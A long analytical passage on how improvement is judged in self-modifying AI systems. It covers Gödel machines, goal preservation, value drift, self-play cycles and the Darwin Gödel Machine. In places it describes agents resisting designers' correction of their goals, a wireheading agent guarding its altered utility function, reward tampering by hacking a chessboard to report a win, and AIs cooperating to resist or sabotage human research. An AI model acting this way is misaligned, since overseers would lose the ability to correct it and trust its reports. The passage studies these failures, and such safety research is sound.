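A system can also judge its own changes. An agent with a utility function already has a standard for comparing possible successors, so nobody has to supply a list of tasks or a set of weights. But a rewrite can change the utility function too, as some did in the greenhouse. The versions before and after the change may then disagree about whether it was an improvement.

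### Proof before every rewrite

In a Gödel machine, only the version that exists before a change judges whether the change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that starts with two programs, one that interacts with the outside world and may do so badly, and another that searches for proofs. The initial code also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the code itself, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

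The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that running the rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

A machine that leaves its code unchanged goes on searching and may still rewrite itself later. Suppose a greenhouse controller's present code would produce 50 kilograms of tomatoes a season. Tonight it finds a rewrite that would produce 60 but would delete the proof searcher. If it waited, it would find a rewrite tomorrow that produces 80. Waiting is then worth almost 80, so if the controller's axioms are true, it can't prove that tonight's rewrite is better. Schmidhuber calls rewrites that pass this test globally optimal, but this means only that they are better than waiting for whatever the machine's own search would find later. There may be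 much better rewrites that the search would never reach.

The machine often needs to prove only which option is better, not by how much. If a rewrite doubles the speed of the proof searcher and takes a moment to install, the benefit over a long running time may be easy to prove. A machine that will run for a hundred years might even prove that it should spend the first ten building faster hardware.

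A Gödel machine can also rewrite its own utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. It may even prove that it should become less intelligent. Schmidhuber's example is an environment in which the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as quickly as possible. The machine might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, much like an agent that accepts the simpleton gambit.

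Like other gates that require proof, a Gödel machine misses some real improvements, and it also faces the Löbian obstacle. Schmidhuber argues that the unprovable improvements shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much with them either. That seems wrong, since engineers often adopt changes based on tests. If the machine's axioms covered probability, which Schmidhuber allows, it could do something similar by proving that a rewrite has higher expected utility without proving that it will help. But that conclusion would still depend on the designers' assumptions about the world.

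### Three agents and the goals they use

Everitt and colleagues drop the requirement of proof and ask which rewrites an agent would choose if it could make any rewrite at any time. In their model, one part of each action affects the world. The other part selects either the policy that will choose the next action or the utility function that the next version will try to maximize.

Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1. An agent's total discounted utility is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

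Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model. A program that updates its estimates by a fixed rule still has a single policy, because a policy specifies an action for every possible history. Only replacing that policy counts, so the definition is narrower than one that includes every parameter change.

The model's three types of agent differ in which utility function they use to score the future and which policy they expect to be in control by then.

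| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects to be in control | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goals it will have then | either policy, with the same result | seeks it | comes to care only about survival |
| Ignorant | its present goals | its present policy | indifferent | damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | its present goals | whichever policy it installs | avoids harmful changes | resists correction |

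Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It gets a reward for winning, but a bug in the interface also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

The hedonistic agent types the command because every future step will then have a utility of 1, which adds up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). After that, no chess move is better than any other, and in the worst case the agent's only remaining goal is to stop anyone from restoring the old function. Unlike an agent with a delusion box, which falsifies its observations, this agent changes how it values them.

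The ignorant agent expects to go on playing as it does now, whatever it installs. It therefore assigns the same value to a successor that plays well as to one that always resigns, and it may install either. Similarly, the gate in greenhouse version E checks when a rewrite waters the plants but not which gate the rewrite contains, so E can't predict that F will reverse the change.

The realistic agent predicts that after the command it would have no reason to win. That outcome is worse by its present goals, so it keeps playing chess.

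The proof that realistic agents preserve their goals works by induction. Suppose the first version acts optimally by its own utility function, but installs a successor that would act worse, by that same function, after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so installing this successor has a lower expected utility than keeping the old policy. This contradicts the assumption that the first version acts optimally. The successor must therefore also act optimally by that function, and the same reasoning applies to its own successor.

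Hibbard had already shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that choose arbitrarily between equally good rewrites. Agents following these policies may modify themselves, but only in ways that are no worse by their original standard.

The theorem assumes that the agent always chooses the best action, that it knows what each rewrite would do, and that its beliefs and utilities don't depend on which rewrites it has made. It doesn't cover rewrites made by someone else, and it doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its observations. For example, the realistic chess player won't change its goal of winning, but it might hack the chessboard program to report a win.

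A less obvious limitation is that the theorem doesn't show that the agent can improve. The first version already acts optimally, so no successor can do better by its standard, and the theorem guarantees only that none does worse. Even a faster program would be no improvement, because thinking takes no time in the model. A Gödel machine can improve because it may start with a poor program. An agent that judges changes by its own goals can improve only if it currently falls short of them, but the theorem assumes an agent that always chooses optimally.

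Goal preservation can also work against the designers, because the agent judges improvement by the utility function it has now. If the designers find a mistake in that function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. They may have intended the function to change as the agent learns what people want, but the agent has reason to stop that learning. They may also have programmed it to try random actions occasionally to learn more about the world. Random actions usually lower expected utility, so the agent may remove that code.

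### How small errors of choice can grow

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but lets the agent's expected total utility at the first step be up to ε below the best possible. Such an agent may fail to preserve its goals nearly perfectly, even though its choices are nearly perfect at the start.

Suppose that the version in control at step *t* will lose an amount δ from then on. Step *t* is *t* − 1 steps away from the start, so the first version counts this loss as only γ^(*t*−1) × δ. Its total error is at most ε, so γ^(*t*−1) × δ can't exceed ε. Nor can any version lose more than the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). Therefore:

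expected loss from step *t* onward ≤ the smaller of ε/γ^(*t*−1) and 1/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this limit grows about tenfold every 22 steps.

| Step | Largest expected loss from then on | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 23 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 45 | 1.03 | 10% |
| 67 | 10 | 100% |

A greenhouse controller could come this close to the limit. Suppose a night of correct watering has a utility of 1 and a night without water has a utility of 0. Each version installs an almost identical successor, and the versions water correctly for the first 66 nights but never after that. On the first night, the discount makes watering 66 nights later worth about a thousandth of that night's watering, so the total loss from night 67 onward counts as slightly less than 0.01. The first version's error is therefore within its limit. On night 67, the same loss counts as the full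 10.

Judged by the first version's standard, the loss never exceeds ε. If the designers care as little about the distant future as the discounting implies, nothing has gone wrong. But Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may discount the future only to make the calculations manageable. In that case, an error that is small by the agent's standard could be a disaster by theirs. A higher discount factor postpones the problem. With γ = 0.99 and a starting error that is still 0.1 percent of the maximum, the limit doesn't reach the maximum until step 689.

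The limit is an average over everything that might happen, so an unlucky agent can fail much sooner. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of frost on the first night, and the controller installs a successor that would never water again after a frost. The expected loss is about 0.009, which is within the permitted error. But if the frost comes, the controller loses everything from the second night on.

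Tětek and colleagues contrast this decline with the steady performance of an agent that can't modify itself. That contrast depends partly on how the fixed agent's error is defined. A program that never changes could also contain an instruction to stop watering on night 67, and its error would be just as small on the first night. The comparison therefore works only if the fixed agent's error stays below ε in every situation it could reach. A small error at the start doesn't guarantee that a self-modifying agent's successors will meet the same limit.

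Tětek and colleagues rule out a guarantee based only on the first version's small error. They describe worst cases and don't claim that every such agent will decline. They also leave out human correction. A later version might notice and repair an earlier mistake.

Errors of knowledge don't compound in this way. Suppose an agent always chooses the best action according to its own beliefs and utility function, but the utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. With γ = 0.9, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 out of a possible 10. That limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. If its beliefs about what it will observe next are wrong by up to 0.01 instead, the limit is about 1.65 and also doesn't grow. The loss from discounting the future too steeply has a fixed limit too.

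The factor of 2 arises because an agent can underrate the best plan and overrate a worse one. If the best plan is worth 5.0 and another is worth 4.8, errors of 0.1 in opposite directions make them look equally good, and the agent may lose 0.2 by choosing the worse one.

The loss stays constant because the agent rejects any successor that would serve its mistaken utility function less well. Each version therefore inherits the same mistake without enlarging it. An agent that chooses badly lacks this protection, because it can err when selecting the version that will make all its later choices.

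A constant loss can still be large. If the utility function is badly wrong from the start, the agent will preserve it just as it would a correct one. When an agent has both kinds of error, the limits on its loss add up, and only the part that comes from bad choices grows.

### When the later version judges

The successor, instead of its predecessor, could judge whether the change was an improvement. Their verdicts can combine in four ways.

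| Earlier version | Later version | Greenhouse example |
|---|---|---|
| approves | approves | A starts watering whenever the soil is dry and becomes B |
| approves | disapproves | E moves watering to dusk and becomes F, which prefers noon |
| disapproves | approves | a fault turns B into D, which prefers to use no water |
| disapproves | disapproves | a fault stops A from watering but leaves its preference for moist soil |

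The later version's approval is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because the change may have caused that approval. The chess player's new utility function returns 1 whatever happens, so it gives a perfect score to the change that introduced it. The earlier version can err in the opposite direction, since a mistaken goal can lead it to reject every correction, including those its successors would welcome.

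Requiring both versions to approve prevents the kind of back-and-forth that E and F go through. F would have to prefer dusk to noon to approve of the change that produced it, and noon to dusk to approve of changing back. But longer cycles are still possible. Suppose three versions, X, Y and Z, rank one another as follows:

- X ranks Y first, itself second and Z last.
- Y ranks Z first, itself second and X last.
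- Z ranks X first, itself second and Y last.

The system can then change from X to Y, from Y to Z and from Z back to X. The versions before and after each change both approve of it, so all three changes count as improvements, even though together they return the system to where it started. Approval by both versions also doesn't guarantee that anyone else benefits, since C and D both approve of the change that kills the grower's tomatoes.

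People face a similar problem when a choice will change what they care about. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), imagines an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they say they love their new lives and that you can't understand what it's like until you try it. But they are vampires now, so it isn't clear how much their enthusiasm should count. Paul thinks some real choices, such as whether to have a first child, have the same structure.

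Paul describes two difficulties. You can't know what the new life would be like until you live it, so you can't assign it a value in advance, as expected utility theory requires. The experience may also change your preferences, and then you have to decide whether to go by the ones you have now or the ones you would acquire. Paul suggests that you can decide by asking whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you will become.

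The first difficulty is often easier to deal with in software, where engineers can test a copy of the successor while the original stays in place, and restore the original if they don't like the result. The second difficulty remains, because two versions can agree about everything the successor would do and still disagree about whether it is good.

A compromise is to judge the change by the earlier version's goals but with the later version's information. Given the grower's discovery about drier soil, the new watering rule counts as an improvement if the controller's goal was a good crop, but no amount of evidence would make it one if the goal was moist soil for its own sake. The compromise therefore separates learning from a change of goals, but it allows a goal to be corrected only if that goal served a more basic one.

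Schmidhuber's earlier work includes a practical method of this kind, the success-story algorithm. From time to time, it checks whether reward has come in faster since each self-modification and undoes those that didn't lead to an increase. The algorithm judges changes afterwards, using evidence that the earlier version lacked, but its only criterion is the rate of reward, so a modification that faked the reward would still pass.

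### Small steps down a slope

A standard that compares each version only with its predecessor can allow a large change in small steps that it would rule out in a single step. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) illustrates this with an imaginary offer to Gandhi. Gandhi refuses a pill that would turn him into a murderer, even for $1 million, because he doesn't want people to die. But he might accept $1 million for a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to kill, since he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could save lives by giving the money to charity.

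Suppose Gandhi is comfortable with losing five percentage points of his reluctance to murder, but no more. He takes five pills and intends to stop at 95 percent. But he is now slightly less opposed to murder, and he is comfortable with going down to 90 percent. If every later Gandhi reasons the same way, he ends up with $100 million and no reluctance after 100 pills, an exchange the original Gandhi would never have agreed to.

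Refusing the first pill seems excessive, since one pill would hardly change Gandhi. Alexander's solution is for him to commit in advance. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, to be destroyed if Gandhi takes more than five pills. He would then have $5 million and 95 percent of his reluctance, even though the Gandhi who had taken five pills would prefer to continue.

A realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, would predict the later choices and count them against the first pill. It would take that pill only if it could make sure it would eventually stop. Gandhi takes every pill because he makes the ignorant agent's mistake of judging each decision as if his present self would make all the later ones.

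*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018) applies the example to software. An agent finds that it could decide faster if it spent less time considering every way its actions might hurt people. It is confident that a version with 95 percent of its reluctance to hurt people would still be safe, so it makes the change. The next version reasons the same way and modifies itself again, which leaves 90.25 percent of the original reluctance. At this rate, less than half is left after 14 modifications. The harm might not appear until much later, perhaps only in an unusual situation, so tests of each version could miss it.

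Commenters on that essay objected that almost any AI would want to prevent such drift itself, which leaves designers less to solve, except perhaps in systems that start far below human ability. The author replied that even an AI as intelligent as a person might misjudge how a small change would affect its later decisions. Tětek and colleagues' result gives that reply some support, since a small error in an agent's choices can be enough to cause drift. Commenters also objected that some drift is a correction, because an agent may have to adjust one of its values to make it consistent with the rest.

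Designers could prevent the slide by comparing each candidate with a saved copy of the first version instead of with its immediate predecessor. A 5 percent limit would then apply to the total change. Like Gandhi's friend, the saved copy and the rule would have to be beyond the system's control. This safeguard would also limit the kind of correction the second commenter had in mind.

### Reasons to refuse an improvement

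An agent that foresees a change in its goals might decide not to become more capable. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many AIs would have good reason to make this decision. The paper describes in detail what Chalmers calls a motivational defeater. People worry that a highly capable AI might not share their goals and might harm them in pursuit of its own. Salib points out that an AI considering a more capable successor would have the same worry.

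Giving the successor the same objective may not solve the problem. An AI rewarded in training for making paper clips may come to value something that usually accompanied the reward, such as bending metal. In an experiment that Salib describes, an agent learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were always scarce. Researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. Only the chests had earned it a reward, but it had apparently learned to value the keys as well.

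Suppose the metal-bending AI trains a successor with the original reward for paper clips. The successor may discover that casting them is more efficient and come to value casting. It would then be an improvement as measured by the number of paper clips, but a failure by the standard of the AI that built it. The first AI can't simply copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters that it may not be able to interpret.

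A system that modifies itself runs the same risk as one that builds a separate successor. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Salib adds that the new version would not want to change back, because it would want to preserve its new goals. The earlier version would then have made a change that it would have rejected but that the new version approves of.

Salib expects AIs to become able first to recognize this danger, then to improve themselves, and only later to make a successor share their goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at about human ability, at least if AIs have any influence over it. The growing use of AI in AI research is weak evidence against this, because developers usually assign that work. Developers could also continue regardless of what AIs preferred, although Salib suggests that AIs might cooperate to resist, or even sabotage human research.

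The best reply is that an AI can become more capable without retraining itself. It could run on faster processors, make exact copies of itself, learn more about the world or build specialized tools. Salib addresses some of these options. He argues that if the AI's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, an exact copy is a competitor, and that a large group of copies may behave in ways none of them intended. He concedes that faster hardware is relatively safe, but thinks the AI might have to do something conspicuous to get it, such as building a chip factory, and that great speed could still alter its priorities. These answers show that the safer methods carry some risk, but not that the risk is high enough to rule them out. The argument is more convincing about retraining, which can change both an AI's abilities and its goals.

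Even then, the AI has to weigh the risk against the benefit. An agent that maximizes expected utility doesn't need a guarantee that its successor will share its goals, although *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* (2023), an earlier forum post with a similar argument, concludes that an agent shouldn't improve itself without one. Suppose that the agent expects a utility of 10 if it stays as it is, 100 if it builds a successor that shares its goals, and 0 if the successor doesn't share them. It should go ahead if the chance of shared goals is above 10 percent. If a successor with different goals would do active harm, for a utility of −50, the chance has to be above 40 percent. If the agent already expects 90 without any change, the chance has to be above 90 percent even if a successor with different goals would do no active harm. An agent that is far from achieving its goals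 may therefore accept a large risk that its successor won't share them, but it has little reason to improve itself once it has nearly achieved them.

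## Finding a direction in the process itself

Someone has to choose any score, list of tasks or utility function. It might seem more neutral to ignore goals and check whether the changes from one version of a process to the next themselves have a direction.

Mathematicians describe such a direction with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that changes in only one direction along every path a system can take. Energy is a Lyapunov function for a marble rolling in a bowl, because friction keeps lowering the marble's energy until it comes to rest. A Lyapunov function for a self-modifying system would give every version a number that each modification lowers. The choice of lowering over raising is only a convention, since changing the function's sign reverses its direction.

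### Conley's theorem

No quantity can fall at every step of a process that returns to where it started, as the greenhouse does in its noon-and-dusk cycle. In work published in 1978, the mathematician Charles Conley proved that such returns are essentially the only obstacle. His theorem states that a continuous process on a bounded, closed space splits into parts that recur and parts along which some quantity always falls. A process is continuous if similar states have similar successors. *Conley's fundamental theorem for a class of hybrid systems* (2020) extends the result to some systems that combine gradual change with sudden jumps.

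Franks (2017), in *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions*, proves the theorem for processes that move in steps. Let *f*(*x*) be the state that follows *x*. A state is chain recurrent if the process can get back to it with the help of errors smaller than ε at each step, however small ε is. The theorem guarantees a continuous function *g* with two main properties:

- If *x* is not chain recurrent, *g*(*f*(*x*)) < *g*(*x*).
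- Two chain recurrent states have the same value of *g* exactly when arbitrarily small errors can take the process from each to the other.

The errors matter for a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Every position is a fixed point, but tiny errors can eventually move the dial from any position to any other. All the positions therefore form one recurrent part, and *g* has the same value at each of them.

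On a finite map like the greenhouse, a small enough ε rules out all errors, so only fixed points and cycles recur. Franks's proof assumes that each state has exactly one predecessor. That isn't true of the greenhouse, but it has only six versions, so we can assign the numbers by hand.

| Version | Next version | Does it recur? | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | no | 3 |
| B | B | yes | 0 |
| C | D | no | 3 |
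| D | D | yes | 1 |
| E | F | yes | 2 |
| F | E | yes | 2 |

The number falls from A to B and from C to D, and it stays the same around the E–F cycle. We could swap the numbers for B and D, because no path connects them. As *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) explains, a process gives its recurrent parts only a partial order. The grower therefore can't use the numbers to judge whether B is better than D. If F led to D instead of E, this part of the map would have a clear direction toward dead tomatoes, because *g* would have to fall from E to F and again from F to D.

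Franks's proof shows why the direction by itself doesn't measure value. For each attractor, Franks finds the matching "repeller", the region the process would approach if it ran backward. He then divides a state's distance from the attractor by the sum of its distances from the attractor and the repeller. He adjusts the result so that it falls at every step, then adds up these functions for all the attractors. The total depends on how far the process is from where it is heading, whether or not that destination is good.

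Suppose a system retains a fraction *x* of its original vocabulary, and each modification squares *x*. Starting from 0.9, the fraction shrinks to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. The attractor is 0 and the repeller is 1, so Franks's ratio is *x*/(*x* + (1 − *x*)), which equals *x*. Someone who valued a small vocabulary could call every step an improvement. Similarly, someone who valued concentration could call it steady improvement when a bell curve collapses after being repeatedly fitted to its own samples.

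Nearly every process improves something in this sense. The exceptions are processes in which everything recurs, such as the movement of a clock hand. The theorem does not cover a process that grows without limit, but the size of such a process already changes in one direction.

A Lyapunov function can still be useful to engineers. If a modification starts from a state that isn't chain recurrent, the process can't return to that state by itself, even with very small errors. Engineers who knew this would have a good reason to save a copy of the state before the modification.

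### Winning in circles

A contest between versions requires a simpler standard than scoring each one, because it only needs a rule for what counts as winning. In self-play, a system trains against itself, and each version that beats the current one becomes the next opponent. Programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way.

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out that self-play relies on the assumption that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a system that always plays rock could change to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. It would beat its predecessor every time without getting better at the game.

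This can also happen within a single biological lineage. In *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020) grew yeast for 1,000 generations and regularly froze samples so they could later make descendants compete with their ancestors. In one population, yeast from generation 335 was 3.8 percent fitter than the original yeast, and yeast from generation 1,000 was 1.2 percent fitter than yeast from generation 335. If these gains had added up, the last yeast would have been about 5 percent fitter than the original, but it often lost when the two competed.

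The original yeast carried a virus that made a toxin and also protected its host from that toxin. By generation 335 the virus no longer made the toxin, and by generation 1,000 it no longer gave protection either. Meanwhile, mutations in the yeast's own genes had made it grow better. When the researchers removed the virus from the original yeast, the last generation of yeast beat it by 4.3 percent. When the original yeast kept the virus, the last generation could still win if it started as a large enough share of the mixture, so which yeast was fitter depended on both the virus and the starting proportions.

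In *Failure to progress*, a commentary on the experiment, Greig and Ono (2021) add that "evolve" originally meant to unroll, which implied a form that existed from the start. Like "self-improvement", the word implied a direction.

### Ratings and cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the results of any two-player contest of this kind split into a rating part and a cyclic part. In the rating part, each player has a number, and one player beats another by the difference between their numbers. In the cyclic part, each player's wins and losses cancel out.

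Suppose A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1. A player's rating is its average result against everyone in the pool, including a tie with itself:

- A: (0 + 3 − 1)/3 = 2/3
- B: (−3 + 0 + 3)/3 = 0
- C: (1 − 3 + 0)/3 = −2/3

Subtracting the predicted margins from the actual ones leaves a cycle of strength 7/3.

| Contest | Actual margin | Predicted by ratings | Left for the cycle |
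|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| B against C | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| C against A | 1 | −4/3 | 7/3 |

Self-play could go from C to B to A and back to C, with each new player beating the last. The first two changes each raise the rating by 2/3, and the third lowers it by 4/3. The cycle accounts for about 86 percent of the sum of the squared margins, so "A is the best player" describes these results poorly.

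Biologists use a similar calculation. If fitness differences added up, the differences around any loop of three strains would sum to zero. For A, B and C, the sum is 7, three times the strength of the cycle. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports that for several combinations of bacteria or other competing strains, the sum typically differed from zero by around 20 percent in either direction.

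The ratings also depend on who is in the pool. If a second copy of C joins, A's rating falls to 1/4 and B's rises to 3/4, so B overtakes A even though no player has changed. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes the same weakness in Elo ratings, which near-copies of a player can distort. A self-modifying system that leaves many similar versions in its archive could therefore change its apparent progress without playing any better.

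The cyclic part can be nonzero even when no players beat each other in a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C by 1, and B beats C by 1. The order is clearly A, B, C, but the calculation still leaves a cycle of strength 1/3, because A's margin over C is 1, while A's margin over B and B's margin over C add up to 2. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, prove that Elo can fail to recover the order even in some simple games that have no cycles.

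One remedy is to make each new version face many of its ancestors. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested this in *Digital Red Queen* (2026) using Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. A language model wrote and modified the programs. Each round's new champion had to beat either the previous champion or several earlier ones. Extending that history from one round to ten reduced the number of three-program cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by 77 percent.

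To test whether the champions were improving in general, the researchers ran them against 317 programs written by people. The share that a champion could beat or tie rose over the rounds, even when training was only against the latest champion. Real progress and cycles can therefore occur in the same process. Champions from 96 separate runs also became more alike in behavior, though not in code. This suggests a weak attractor, but the evidence that play was getting stronger came from the tests against human-written programs.

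Balduzzi and colleagues suggest judging whole populations instead of single players. When two populations compete, each uses the best mixture of its players, and its score is its expected margin over the other. A population that contains only rock loses to paper, but one that also contains paper and scissors can at least tie with any opponent. Adding a player never lowers a population's score, so the score of a system that keeps its old versions can't fall, though its newest version may still lose to its first.

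Conley's theorem offers another way to judge competing agents, by where competition leads. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) models a population whose members tend to copy more successful ones and occasionally change strategy at random. It ranks strategies by the share of time the population spends using each in the long run. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy gets a third. With strong enough selection, A, B and C would also get a third each, because the ranking then depends only on who wins, not by how much. They would therefore rank equally, even though A has the best average margin.

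### Novelty needs an observer

One could also ask whether the system keeps producing anything new, rather than whether later versions win. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended from an observer's point of view if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable. These artifacts could be designs, programs or successive versions of an agent.

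Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t*. The definition has two conditions:

- The system is novel if, whatever the observer has already seen, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict than any given future one.
- It is learnable if seeing more artifacts always makes a future one easier to predict, so ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*.

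A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the static, later static is no harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, it fails the learnability condition, because seeing the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse couldn't learn from the designs, and an alien that knew everything about aerospace wouldn't find them new, but an engineering student could find them both new and learnable. Similarly, someone who already knew perfect play in Go would see nothing new in AlphaZero's successive strategies if they judged each strategy by how often it won against perfect play.

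The observer also decides which errors count. A research student might try to predict a paper's method and ignore its font, while a typographer might try to predict the font and ignore the method. Hughes and colleagues say that the observer's loss function, which measures the errors, represents what the observer finds interesting. The loss function therefore brings a standard back into the definition. If a greenhouse controller killed its tomatoes in a new way every year, with each method building on the last, it could be open-ended for a plant pathologist but useless to the grower.

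*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition but notes this subjectivity. Hughes and colleagues reply that open-endedness is objective and measurable once someone has chosen the observer. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if their predictions come to resemble Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that favors simple explanations. *The importance of the observer in science* similarly argues that complexity depends on the observer, but that there is a natural observer to choose wherever the idea of complexity applies.

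These replies are somewhat persuasive, because good predictors who see the same data often do converge. But predictors can agree about what will happen next and still disagree about whether the method or the font matters.

Even with a fixed observer, the definition can count aimless drift as open-ended. Suppose each number a system outputs is the previous one plus a random step with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After seeing *t* outputs, the observer's best prediction for output *T* is the latest number, and the expected squared error is *T* − *t*. After 10 outputs, the error is 1 for the eleventh and 10 for the twentieth, so later outputs are harder to predict. After 15 outputs, the error for the twentieth falls to 5, so seeing more outputs improves the prediction. The system therefore meets both conditions. The average output of a system that trains only on its own data can drift in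 the same way. Hughes and colleagues suggest subtracting an estimate of pure chance from the observer's error, which would probably exclude this example.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object more broadly that a stream of novel, learnable behavior need not help an agent perform better. They study bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. Their definition uses the "bit-equivalent" of a reward level, which is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action with that expected reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising the average bit-equivalent of its rewards at least in proportion to time.

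With eight possible actions, the bit-equivalent cannot exceed 3 bits, because 3 bits are enough to specify any of the eight. The agent could learn one action's reward to a million decimal places, but those digits wouldn't help it choose. By contrast, Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment with infinitely many switches. Each switch adds an unknown amount to the reward, with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. About 16 percent of the switches are worth turning on, and there are always more to test, so the agent can keep using new information to earn more reward.

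This fixes the problem of useless novelty by putting a goal back into the definition, so someone again has to choose the reward.

Other researchers doubt that any measure chosen in advance can work. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) reports Stepney and Hickinbotham's objection that truly open-ended behavior will move outside whatever measure people choose. *TerraLingua* (2026) observes that most definitions require researchers to specify which kinds of novelty to look for, although open-ended systems may produce kinds nobody anticipated. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) favors studying the mechanisms that produce novelty, not just measuring it.

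The opposite worry is that the requirements are too easy to meet. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) discusses a simple evolving program that, according to its creator, Hintze, met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution. Hintze concluded that researchers should focus on defining complexity and diversity. Taylor agrees that those definitions matter but still considers open-endedness worth studying in its own right.

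### Detecting stagnation

The best defense of novelty measures is that they can detect when a process has stopped producing anything new, even if they don't measure whether new things are good. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in simulated 3D worlds. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, because the tasks weren't varied enough and its neural network was too small. The plateau gave engineers a reason to look for these limits, and both a larger network and more tasks helped the agent handle a wider range of worlds.

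Novelty measures can also detect narrowing in systems already in use. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (*Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, 2026) studied 30,076 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that people configure and steer. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distances between posts. Over several weeks, each agent's posts tended to become less varied, and different agents' posts became slightly more alike.

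The agents' posts also moved modestly further from a sample of human Reddit posts. Someone who measured only that distance would have concluded that the agents were becoming more novel, even though their output was narrowing. The choice of comparison text therefore affects the conclusion, just as the choice of observer does. Lai and colleagues caution that the distance from Reddit also reflects topic, length and typical AI phrasing, so they don't treat it as a measure of creativity.

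Designers can use falling novelty as a warning without making novelty the goal. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025) describes an art-making agent that tries more diverse combinations of concepts when novelty falls. The agent's novelty score depends on a model that represents text and images as numbers, and the paper treats that model as a stand-in for human perception.

Such a warning is less useful for a system that has good reason to stop changing. In the greenhouse, both B and D would trigger it because neither produces a new version, but the grower would want to leave B alone and replace D.

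## What working self-improving AI systems show

Most existing self-improving AI systems use the simplest standard of improvement, a higher score on a fixed set of tasks. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof that a change will help. In practice nobody can prove this about a coding agent's changes to itself, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used tests instead in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

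The agent is a language model with Python scaffolding that gives the model its tools and instructions. The model's weights never change, so a successor differs from its parent only in its scaffolding. The system starts with one agent and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high benchmark scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
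2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

This gate is very lenient, so the benchmark affects the process mainly through the choice of parents. In one run, the best agent's lineage included two versions that scored lower than their parents. A gate that required a higher score every time would have rejected both.

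That run used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, filtered by people to remove unsolvable ones. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the test problems, compared with 20 percent for the original. It could now replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. It also made several attempts at each problem and used a language model to choose the best.

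A second run used Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages. The score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate a gain, and here the gain was about a third smaller on the full benchmark.

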